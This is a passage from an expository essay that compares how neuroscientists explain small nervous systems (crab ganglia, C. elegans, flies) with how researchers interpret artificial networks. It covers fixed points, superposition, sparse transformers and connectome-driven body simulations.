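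The escape and release circuits behaved differently when disturbed. Increasing the current activated by inhibition sped up the escape circuits and slowed the release circuits. Warming disrupted the release circuits more than the escape circuits. Adding a current like the one that neuromodulators activate could restart release circuits that had stopped, but did little for escape circuits. A drug that acts on one of these currents could therefore have opposite effects in two animals whose rhythms look alike.

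Natural circuits can combine release and escape. In the leech, pairs of neurons that inhibit each other set the timing of the heartbeat. According to *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches*, a calcium current slowly fades in the active neuron while another current slowly builds up in the silent one, so each switch between the neurons is partly release and partly escape.

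### A loop in the worm's brain

A reader can follow two neurons through the whole cycle in a table, but biologists studying the worm need a way to summarise more than a hundred neurons at once. In *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) held five worms still and recorded between 107 and 131 neurons in each for 18 minutes. They used principal component analysis, which finds patterns of activity that many neurons share and gives the strength of each pattern at any moment as a single number. Three such numbers accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in how fast the neurons' signals were changing.

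The three numbers traced a loop when plotted against each other, and the worm's brain activity repeated this loop at irregular intervals. To find out what the loop meant, Kato and colleagues recorded some of the same neurons in crawling worms. The neuron RIM, for example, became more active only during reversals. They used such matches to label each stretch of the loop with a movement: crawling forward, slowing down, reversing, then turning towards the back or the belly and crawling forward again. The loop splits where the worm can turn either way, with a separate branch for each kind of turn.

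The worms in the main recordings were not moving, so the loop seems to represent commands rather than feedback from the muscles. Silencing AVA, a neuron that carries the command to reverse, supports this. Crawling worms with silenced AVA neurons stopped reversing, but in immobilised worms, activity in the rest of the brain still followed much the same loop. AVA is therefore necessary for reversing but does not generate the cycle, though an experimenter who watched only the worms' behaviour could easily have thought it did.

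Kato and colleagues analysed rates of change partly because these gave tidier paths than the signals themselves. Sorting the neurons by when they became active gave the same branches, which eases the concern that using rates of change made the loop look neater than it is. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* later found a very similar cycle in recordings that also covered the nerve cord and tail. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that freely crawling worms show similar correlations across the brain, with some differences.

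The loop briefly describes what much of the worm's brain does, but it doesn't explain what moves the brain's activity around the loop. Similarly, a plot of neuron A's activity against neuron B's would show the two taking turns without showing that fatigue causes them to switch.

### Fifteen neurons driven by 112

In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) tried to explain the worm's switches between crawling forward and reversing. Their model has a core of 15 neurons: five that favour forward movement, eight that favour reversal and two that connect strongly with both groups. Another 112 neurons feed into the core, and the model uses recordings of their activity from real worms instead of simulating them.

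Each core neuron's activity x changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + 10 Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

The first term describes what the neuron would do alone. Morrison and Young based its shape on electrical measurements of worm neurons, so that a typical neuron has one stable state with low activity and one with high activity. The second term represents gap junctions, which make the activities of two connected neurons more similar. The third represents chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is active enough. τ sets the overall speed.

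The connectome gives the strengths of the gap junctions, W, and shows which synapses exist. It doesn't give the synapses' strengths and signs, A, so Morrison and Young estimated these separately from each of 22 recordings and averaged the results. The averaged model still behaved realistically, although averaging can ruin a model, as it did for the bursting neuron of Golowasch and colleagues. They set τ so that the core switched about as often as real neurons do.

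Given one worm's recorded inputs, the model switched irregularly between forward and reverse at times close to the worm's own. It stayed in each state for about 12 to 20 seconds on average, as the worm did. Its neurons also formed the same two opposed groups. Without chemical synapses, the neurons in each group stayed in sync but no longer switched clearly. Without gap junctions, they still switched but drifted out of sync.

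Some simulated ablations matched experiments too. Removing the RIB neurons cut the share of time spent moving forward from 46 to 23 per cent and made pauses more common, which fits the slower crawling seen in real worms without RIB. Removing AIB reproduced the longer forward runs seen in real worms, but not their less frequent reversals.

The main open question is what causes the switching. Without its recorded inputs, the core settles at a fixed point. Morrison and Young take this to mean that the worm switches in response to signals from many other neurons. But in a real worm the core also influences those neurons, and the model leaves that feedback out. Kato's loop involved most of the active neurons in the brain, so the recorded inputs probably contain information about when the worm would switch. The model better explains how 15 neurons could turn those inputs into two clear states than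 why the switches happen when they do.

The model also leaves out PVC, the interneuron that Chalfie found essential for the response to tail touch, because the recordings did not include it. When Morrison and Young stimulated the model's neurons one at a time, the forward neurons always inhibited the reversal neurons, but in the atlas by Randi and colleagues, the effects were mixed. Signals travelling through neurons outside the core could explain the difference.

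### Networks with and without feedback

Many artificial networks, such as MLPs, are feedforward. They have no loops, so once trained, their activity cannot settle, oscillate or persist from one input to the next. A transformer that writes text is a partial exception, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

Recurrent networks have loops, but one that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with a layer for each step, all using the same weights. ARC's 432-weight network, which reads ten numbers, could be drawn as ten such layers. It stops after the tenth number, so whether it would eventually settle or oscillate doesn't affect its answers. A network that has to hold a memory for an unknown time, or keep producing a rhythm, depends on what its loops do in the long run.

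### Finding where a network stands still

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, worked out a way to understand such networks from their fixed points. Let F(x) be the list of rates at which the neurons' activities change when the network is in state x. A computer starts from many states that the network passes through while working and adjusts each one to reduce

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

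This quantity measures how fast the network's activity is changing, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The next step is to linearise, which means approximating the network's behaviour near each fixed point by proportional changes. A small push dies away in some directions and grows in others, and it may rotate as it does so.

The half-centre without fatigue is a small example. If each output moves towards the value that its equation gives, there are three fixed points. A wins at one, B wins at another, and at the third both neurons have an output of 10/3. Near this balanced state,

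d(A − B)/dt = A − B

d(A + B)/dt = 20 − 3(A + B)

Any difference between the neurons grows, but their sum returns to 20/3. A fixed point like this is called a saddle. It resembles a mountain pass, where a ball could balance but the slightest push to either side would send it down into one of two valleys. Here the valleys are the two memories, and the saddle marks the boundary between them. Running the network would rarely reveal the saddle, because the network does not stay there.

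Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 neurons that they had trained to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. Three signs make eight possible memories. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points:

- Eight were stable, one for each memory.
- Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, between pairs of memories.
- Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

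To check what the saddles did, they gave the network pulses of increasing strength. Weak pulses left the memory unchanged. Stronger pulses brought the network's state closer to a saddle, and once a pulse was strong enough, the state crossed over to the new memory. So a diagram of a cube, with memories at the corners, can explain a network with a million recurrent connections.

The method can also explain rhythms. Another network, with 200 neurons, produced a wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of the network's cycle, where small pushes grew and rotated. The rotation speed closely matched the required frequency, even though the network stayed far from the fixed point as it produced the wave.

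A third network had to report the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size. It needed to hold the two values only until the next pulse, so it stored them in a sheet of states where the activity changed very slowly. A search for only exact fixed points would have missed most of this sheet. Sussillo and Barak also replaced the network with a series of linear approximations and found that these updated the two stored values with small errors. This tests the explanation more strongly than a convincing picture does, but it does not deduce the network's error from its weights.

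All these tasks were deliberately simple, with inputs that were either constant or brief pulses. The authors left open whether the method would help with tasks that need many more dimensions.

### Networks small enough to draw

Another option is to train a network so small that its whole behaviour can be plotted on a graph. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained gated recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals. In one task, two monkeys chose repeatedly between two options, one with a 70 per cent chance of a reward and the other with a 30 per cent chance. The chances swapped at some point in each block of 80 trials.

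Networks with one to four neurons outperformed more than 30 standard models from psychology at predicting the animals' choices, and did about as well as larger networks. They are less simple than they sound, because a network with one or two neurons had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the standard models had 2 to 10. When trained on one animal's data alone, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials to do better than the standard models. For people doing more complicated tasks, networks with 5 to 20 neurons worked best.

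The state of a one-neuron network is a single number, which can represent how strongly the monkey prefers the first option, with zero meaning no preference. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the monkey chooses one of two options and either gets a reward or doesn't. For each outcome, the researchers drew a curve showing how much the preference changes from every starting value. The change is zero where a curve crosses zero, so the fixed points are easy to see.

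For one monkey, the curves for unrewarded choices crossed near zero, so repeated failures would leave the monkey indifferent. If the monkey had reasoned like a statistician who knew that one option was always better, failures with the first option would have made it prefer the second. In a two-neuron network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero, a rule that none of the standard models included. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard model, the model predicted the choices almost as well as the two-neuron network did.

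These networks describe an animal's choices, but the monkey's brain may produce those choices quite differently. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* also notes that single past events can have an outsized effect on people's choices, which suggests a few running totals do not capture everything people remember.

Researchers used the same graphs to correct an explanation of an artificial network. Earlier researchers had trained the network to earn rewards in a related task and concluded from its choices that it was planning with a model of how actions lead to outcomes. But its curves looked much more like the statistician's. Two strategies can produce similar choices, just as escape and release can produce similar rhythms, but the graphs also showed how the network's state changed.

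### How much two or three neurons can do

A small network is easy to draw, but it can still do many different things. Randall Beer's *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) maps how the behaviour of very small networks depends on their parameters. In these networks, activity changes smoothly over time, and each neuron has a bias and a speed of its own as well as its weights. With constant input, each additional neuron makes a new kind of behaviour possible:

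| Neurons | Parameters | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Settling into one state, or into either of two |
| 2 | 8 | A repeating rhythm |
| 3 | 15 | Chaos |

A chaotic system never repeats exactly, and tiny differences between two starting states grow quickly. If a difference of one part in a million doubles at every step, it is as large as the signal after about 20 steps.

Beer concentrates on bifurcations that need two conditions to hold at once. They occur at rare points in the space of parameters, but several regions with different behaviour meet there, so they help to show how the whole space fits together. Some can occur with one neuron, while others need two, three or four. Beer wants a general theory of small circuits, so that theorists would not have to start again with each new example. These neuron counts apply only to networks that change smoothly over time. In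 a network that runs in separate steps, one neuron is enough for a rhythm. If its new value is max(0, 1 − old value), a neuron that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1.

Training does produce some of this variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* describes 10,000 two-neuron networks that differed in only four parameters. Although their task was only to be in a particular state at a particular time, they learned qualitatively different dynamics. Some solutions changed gradually into one another as the parameters varied, while others occupied disconnected regions of parameter space.

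### Exact equations and perfect repeats

Of the difficulties in understanding the crab and worm nervous systems, feedback carries over most fully to artificial networks, but only to recurrent ones. Even with all the weights, someone still has to work out whether a loop will settle, oscillate or become chaotic.

The dynamics of an artificial network are much easier to work out, though. Sussillo and Barak could calculate F for any state, including states the network never visits, so they could find saddles, which are nearly invisible in recordings of ordinary activity. Nobody knows F for a worm. A researcher can also restart an artificial network from exactly the same state and change one thing, such as the strength of a single pulse, but a physiologist cannot return a crab's ganglion to the state it was in a minute ago. Even a chaotic network will repeat its path exactly if the researcher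 runs the same calculation on the same machine.

A search may miss some fixed points, and fixed points are less informative when the input keeps changing. ARC's 432-weight network receives a new random number at every step, so it has no time to settle. Similarly, the core of the worm's premotor model has a fixed point when it gets no input from other neurons, but all of the interesting behaviour happens while other neurons are driving it.

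## Neurons that do several jobs

A small network has fewer neurons to list, but it could be harder to understand than a large one in which every neuron has a single job. If an animal has many tasks and few neurons, each neuron may have to take part in several tasks.

A multifunctional neuron switches roles, so its activity means different things at different times. A neuron can also carry several signals at once, mixed in one activation. Superposition is an extreme form of mixing, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property the network represents, such as whether a word is a verb. An investigator who knows which state the network is in can tell what a neuron's activity means if the neuron only switches roles. She has to look at other neurons too if it mixes signals, and even that may not be enough with superposition.

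### One cell, several roles

Physiologists usually divide the STG's neurons into a pyloric circuit and a gastric mill circuit, naming each neuron for the rhythm it mostly follows. The division is convenient, but many of the neurons switch between the two rhythms, often because a neuromodulator has changed the circuit. Neurons in the two circuits also have many connections with each other, so there is no fixed boundary between the circuits. Physiologists can easily detect a switch by recording both rhythms and seeing which one the neuron is following.

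The worm's sensory neuron ADL has two jobs because its chemical synapses and its gap junctions favour opposite responses to a pheromone. So a recording of ADL alone would not be enough to predict what the worm does. An artificial neuron can also raise one target's activity and lower another's with the same activation, but its weights show this.

Different parts of one worm neuron can carry different signals. Biologists reported in 2012 that an interneuron called RIA has separate calcium signals in different parts of the cell, and that these track head movement. Haspel and colleagues point out that such a neuron can perform several computations at once. The worm may therefore have more than 302 working units, and a recording with one number per neuron misses some of what they do. Recordings of ordinary artificial neurons don't have this problem, because each neuron has a single activation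 at each step.

### How often worm neurons change what they encode

Atanas, Kim and colleagues measured how common mixing and switching are in freely moving worms (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, 2023). They followed 14 worms for 16 minutes each and recorded about 143 neurons in each worm's head. A second camera recorded the worm's crawling speed and direction, head bending and feeding rate. For each neuron, the team then fitted a model that predicted its activity from these behaviours over the preceding seconds.

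On average, 83 of the 143 neurons encoded at least one of the behaviours, meaning that their activity was reliably related to it. About a third of those encoded more than one. For example, while the worm crawled forward, the neuron RMDD was more active when the head bent towards the back. During reversals, it was more active when the head bent towards the belly. To test whether the model was flexible enough to fit anything, the researchers tried to explain each neuron's activity with the behaviour of a different worm. This worked for only 2.7 per cent of neurons.

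The researchers then fitted separate models to the first and second halves of each recording. About 31 per cent of the neurons that encoded behaviour, or roughly 26 of the 143 neurons recorded, changed how they encoded it. The figure was 24 per cent in another 40 worms, whose neurons the researchers could identify by colour. Some neurons began or stopped encoding a behaviour, and others encoded the same behaviour differently. In many recordings, a large group of neurons changed at about the same moment.

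A change in the worm's state could change how its neurons encoded behaviour. When the researchers heated the area around a worm's head by 10 °C for one second, the worm backed away and then fed less for several minutes. In these worms, 35 per cent of the encoding neurons changed in this way. Before the heat, four neurons (MC, M3, M4 and AIN) had been active in bouts that coincided with feeding. Afterwards the bouts continued, but the worm did not feed during them. Two other neurons, M1 and MI, had been most active during pauses in feeding, and the heat raised their activity for the rest of the recording. Atanas and colleagues suggest that M1 and MI may suppress the feeding that the other four would normally cause.

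If so, the four neurons may have kept doing the same thing while a change elsewhere cancelled their effect. Similarly, a neuron in an artificial network can follow a fixed rule but stop predicting the output because another neuron has become active. "Encoding" here also means only a statistical relationship, so a neuron that encodes a movement may cause it or merely receive a signal about it.

The mixing that Atanas and colleagues found does not show that the worm is short of neurons, since 143 are plenty for three behaviours. Mixing need not lose any information either. Suppose two neurons store two signals, p and q, as

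A = p + q

B = p − q

Suppose neuron A's activity is the sum of two signals, p + q, and neuron B's is their difference, p − q. Each neuron responds to both signals, so someone who studied either neuron alone would be confused. But both signals can be recovered from the two neurons together, since (A + B)/2 = p and (A − B)/2 = q. Superposition is harder to undo because there are more signals than neurons.

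### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features with only two neurons. It can give each feature a direction, like three hands on a dial set 120° apart:

Feature 1: (1, 0)

Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature's two numbers are the amounts it adds to the first and second neurons when it is present. To read out a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Reading out feature 1 correctly gives 1, but reading out features 2 and 3 gives −0.5 each, although neither is present. This unwanted signal is called interference. It does no harm here because the usual step of setting negative sums to zero removes it.

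The trouble starts when features occur together:

| Features present | The two neurons | Read-outs for features 1, 2 and 3 | After turning negatives into zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the neurons' activity is the same as when no feature is present.

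The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drop feature 3, always guessing its average value. Which choice is better depends on how often the features occur. If they occur independently and matter equally, the average squared errors are:

| How often each feature is present | Dropping one feature | Sharing two neurons among three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.56 |
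| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The two choices are equally good when each feature is present a third of the time. Sharing is better when features are rarer than that, and its advantage grows as they become rarer, because two of them are seldom present at once.

### From toy networks to language models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that trained networks do this. They trained small networks to compress made-up features through a layer with fewer neurons than features and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks represented more of them, arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Networks without the step that sets negative numbers to zero never gained anything by having features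 share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes might be partly specific to their toy networks. More broadly, they suggested that an ordinary trained network approximates a much larger one in which every neuron has one job. On this view, a small network is like a compressed file, which is shorter than the original but harder to read.

Researchers have since tried to undo the compression. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. They extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights instead, and uses the 2022 toy network as a test case because its true parts are known.

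The connections between features may be hard to read even when the features themselves are readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The network has about 331 million weights when it is written out as direct connections between words, positions and readable features. Some of these weights do only harm. For example, the word fragment "IN" strongly promotes "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection exists because all the connections have to pass through the same 256 numbers. The least influential 70 per cent of the connections could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, but there were still more helpful connections than the original network had parameters.

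Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the compression idea from the other direction. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer, and let only the eight most active neurons in a layer stay active at any moment. Most neurons specialised. One responded to loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story. The researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer combined the roles of about 150 specialised ones. One responded to words for body parts and expressions of time, among other things.

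Korznikov and colleagues knew the specialised neurons, so they could also check the tools, much as Jonas and Kording did with their microprocessor. They gave a sparse autoencoder exactly the right number of directions to find, then compared its directions with the real ones. The average similarity was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A related tool that imitates the layer's whole calculation, rather than just its output, scored 0.71. Neither tool fully recovered the specialised neurons, even though the layer fitted the assumptions behind the tools unusually well.

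### Networks with most of their connections removed

Another option is to prevent the crowding during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), is to have many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

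The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end quoted text with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. In a different circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long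 list would dilute the average and produce a wrong answer. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

In a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. The larger models have fewer connections per neuron, so this fits the idea that crowding is part of what makes networks hard to read. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

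A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but then ran the search on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts. Some parts also responded differently when the search silenced the rest of the model. One responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the circuit. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training, and notes that setting silenced parts to zero, instead of to their average as Gao's team did, may have made the problem worse.

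In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage in text the language model had not seen. Rules passed for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Sparsity helped, but most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no rule that passed.

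### Is a smaller network harder to read?

Korznikov and colleagues also varied the number of neurons directly. They gave a language model the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and had it write a description. They then tested whether the description could identify new passages that activate the same neuron, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Neurons per layer | Most that can be active at once | Score |
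|---|---|---|
| 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The network with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts text about as well as the one in the last row, so in this case the larger sparse network was much easier to read than the smaller dense one. Without the limit, though, adding neurons helped only a little, and each score is uncertain by about 0.05. Neurons in a small network may have to share jobs, but adding more neurons does not by itself stop the sharing.

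The scores are also averages per neuron, and the sparse network has about 41,000 neurons in its five layers, eight times as many as the dense network it matches. Explaining all of it could therefore still take longer. The sparse network has a clear advantage for explaining a single behaviour, because a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of its predictions. Ordinary networks are not always much worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

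Crowding also depends on the task. A small network whose task involves only a few features may have more neurons than it needs, while a large language model may have far more features than neurons. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much sharing to expect.

A person can check a tiny network exhaustively, which is the best reply to the worry about small networks. Three features that are either present or absent have only eight combinations, and a plot of the two neurons shows all three directions at once. ARC also explained its ten-weight network by checking every case, working through all six of its input regions. Nobody can do this for a language model, however specialised its neurons are.

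The reply is weaker for ARC's 432-weight network, which has too many regions to enumerate and mostly densely connected neurons. Crowding is plausibly part of the problem, since ARC's handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons to do slightly better than the trained one does with 16. But nearly all of the ten maxima the handmade network tracks matter on every list, so they would constantly interfere with one another if they shared neurons the way rare features do.

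Positions in the list are better suited to sharing, because only one position can hold the largest number. If ten positions were represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, the directions would be 36° apart. When one position is stored, its read-out would be 1 and its neighbours' would be 0.81, a small difference but enough to pick the right position. This fits the angle code that Martin Keane found when he gave the network simplified lists.

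## Bodies, tasks and what has to be explained

ARC chose both the task for its 432-weight network, finding the second-largest of ten numbers, and the bell curve from which the numbers are drawn. Anyone trying to explain the network therefore knows which inputs count and which answers are right. Nobody has such a specification for the worm, so part of the difficulty of understanding it may come from what biologists are trying to explain.

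Even a rough list of what a worm does is long. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how it crawls, reverses and pauses, and alternates between fast roaming and slower movement with many turns. When its food disappears, it searches nearby, then farther away. It follows gradients of salt and temperature, learns which smells go with food or harm, and has sleep-like states. All of this depends on the worm's body and surroundings as well as its neurons. The neurons activate muscles, which bend the body against whatever surrounds it, and the resulting movement changes what the worm senses next.

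### Simulated worms with bodies

In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control the worm's movement. The simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else, according to the essay in Asterisk. The team knew how the neurons were wired but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values for those properties that produced the right response.

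A group of academics and volunteers began a much more detailed attempt in 2011. The project's roadmap, OpenWorm (2026), describes a simulation with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles for the body and surrounding fluid. The neurons' ion channels are based on measurements of muscle. Signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm has no senses. The project hoped to add a sense of touch by December 2026.

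According to the roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 per cent of a real worm's. That figure is hard to assess because the standard run covers 15 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of the roughly two seconds one crawling wave takes, and the roadmap lists the software for checking movement as broken.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, links nervous system, body and surroundings in a closed loop. According to the review *The embodied brain* (2026), its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target as real worms do. The connectome constrains the model's connections, and anatomy constrains the position of its muscles.

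Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, are unusually clear about where their numbers came from. Their basic model has 279 neurons and treats the body as a flexible rod moving in a plane:

| Part of the model | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured |
| Which muscles each motor neuron drives | Measured |
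| Sign of each chemical synapse | Assumed: GABA inhibits, acetylcholine and glutamate excite |
| Strength of one synapse | One general value for each type of connection |
| Currents injected into neurons to start crawling | Tuned to make the worm travel as far as possible |
| Delay before the body's movement affects the neurons | Varied; half a second gave the most realistic crawling |

Once the simulated worm was moving, the researchers could gradually turn off the injected current, and feedback from the body kept it crawling. The surrounding fluid also affected how the worm moved. The same current produced S-shaped waves in a fluid as thick as agar and C-shaped strokes in one as thin as water, much as in real worms.

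Kim and colleagues then removed neurons from the model to imitate earlier experiments on touch. The results qualitatively matched those from real worms in 19 of 20 cases. The model also unexpectedly predicted that a worm without AVA, which biologists usually describe as a command neuron for reversing, could not escape forwards properly from a touch on the tail.

The researchers tested this by killing AVA in live worms. After a touch on the tail, these worms averaged 19 micrometres a second, close to the model's 13, while intact worms kept up about 140. Sixteen of the 26 worms without AVA also crawled backwards for at least a second. Other recent experiments had suggested the same result, but this is still good evidence for the model, because a model with the wrong connections could easily have failed the test. It is better evidence that the model is right about crawling than that it is right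 about every synapse. For example, acetylcholine is always excitatory in the model, but Randi and colleagues found that acetylcholine from SAAD inhibits OLL.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Lifelike movement is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction of this kind. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for the project's neurons, nevertheless defines success as movement within 15 per cent of recordings. (The roadmap also plans to compare the neurons' activity with the atlas by Randi and colleagues.)

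In early 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, replied with a deliberately absurd model that put a worm's nervous system in a fly's body. It works like this:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the position and movement of its legs and trunk.
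2. A fixed random mixture of these signals goes to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether or not the real neurons detect anything similar.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. Synapse counts set the strengths of the connections, and transmitters set their signs.
4. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

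The researchers trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. They rewarded the model for moving like real flies in recordings. It learned to walk very realistically, although a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose two of the worm's neurons rise and fall as sin t and cos t, and a leg joint has to follow the same rhythm with a delay of 60°. The decoder can mix the two signals:

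sin(t − 60°) = 0.5 sin t − 0.87 cos t

Another joint with a different delay needs only a different pair of numbers. Any two neurons with this rhythm would work, from any animal. Real walking requires more complicated signals, but the decoder was also much more flexible than this mixture. The rhythm in the worm's neurons came partly from the fly, because the moving legs drove those neurons through the sensors.

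Brunton and colleagues compared the worm's wiring to the reservoir in reservoir computing, a method in which a fixed recurrent network supplies varied signals and training adjusts only the part that reads them. They expected a randomly connected network to work equally well. If so, putting a fly's connectome in the middle of the model and getting the same walk would not be evidence that the connectome was right, because the wrong wiring would probably produce that walk too.

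Eon's own fly may have the same problem. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who works on fly connectomes, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

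More demonstrations followed when a new fly connectome came out, including videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had over-learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

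The journal eLife published the sphinx article in August 2026 with three reviews. Its editors judged the evidence for the main claim solid but wanted more analysis. One reviewer asked for a comparison in which a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system replaced the worm's wiring. The same reviewer pointed out that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be easy. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might actually help produce the rhythm. The third reviewer suspected that visual navigation would be harder to fake than walking, and asked how the researchers could have recognised a useless model if it had not been absurd from the start.

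*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison by using several worm connectomes as reservoirs for other tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better, but the results depended heavily on the reservoir's setup and on how biologists had measured the connectome. This makes it more plausible that the sphinx did not need a worm connectome, although nobody seems to have tried a random network in the fly's body.

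### The fly's own wiring, untrained

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the network untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly and put them in a simulated body. They took all the neurons' settings from an earlier model by Shiu's group, which had fitted only one value, the strength of a single synapse, using the fly's response to sugar.

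Two hand-written rules join the network to the body. One converts smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other uses the leg motor neurons to set the size of each leg's steps, and turns the fly based on which side the smell is stronger on. The strength and direction of this turn depend on the valence, the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that favour approach minus the activity of those that favour avoidance.

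Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, most of them behind walls:

| Simulated fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Same numbers and signs of connections, but shuffled partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |

Minnick and colleagues also recorded the leg commands from successful runs, then turned the fly 30° at the start and replayed the commands with its senses switched off. The fly reached 2 per cent of the sources, compared with 94 per cent when it could sense its surroundings from the same starting position. Success therefore depended on sensory feedback, not on a fixed sequence of movements.

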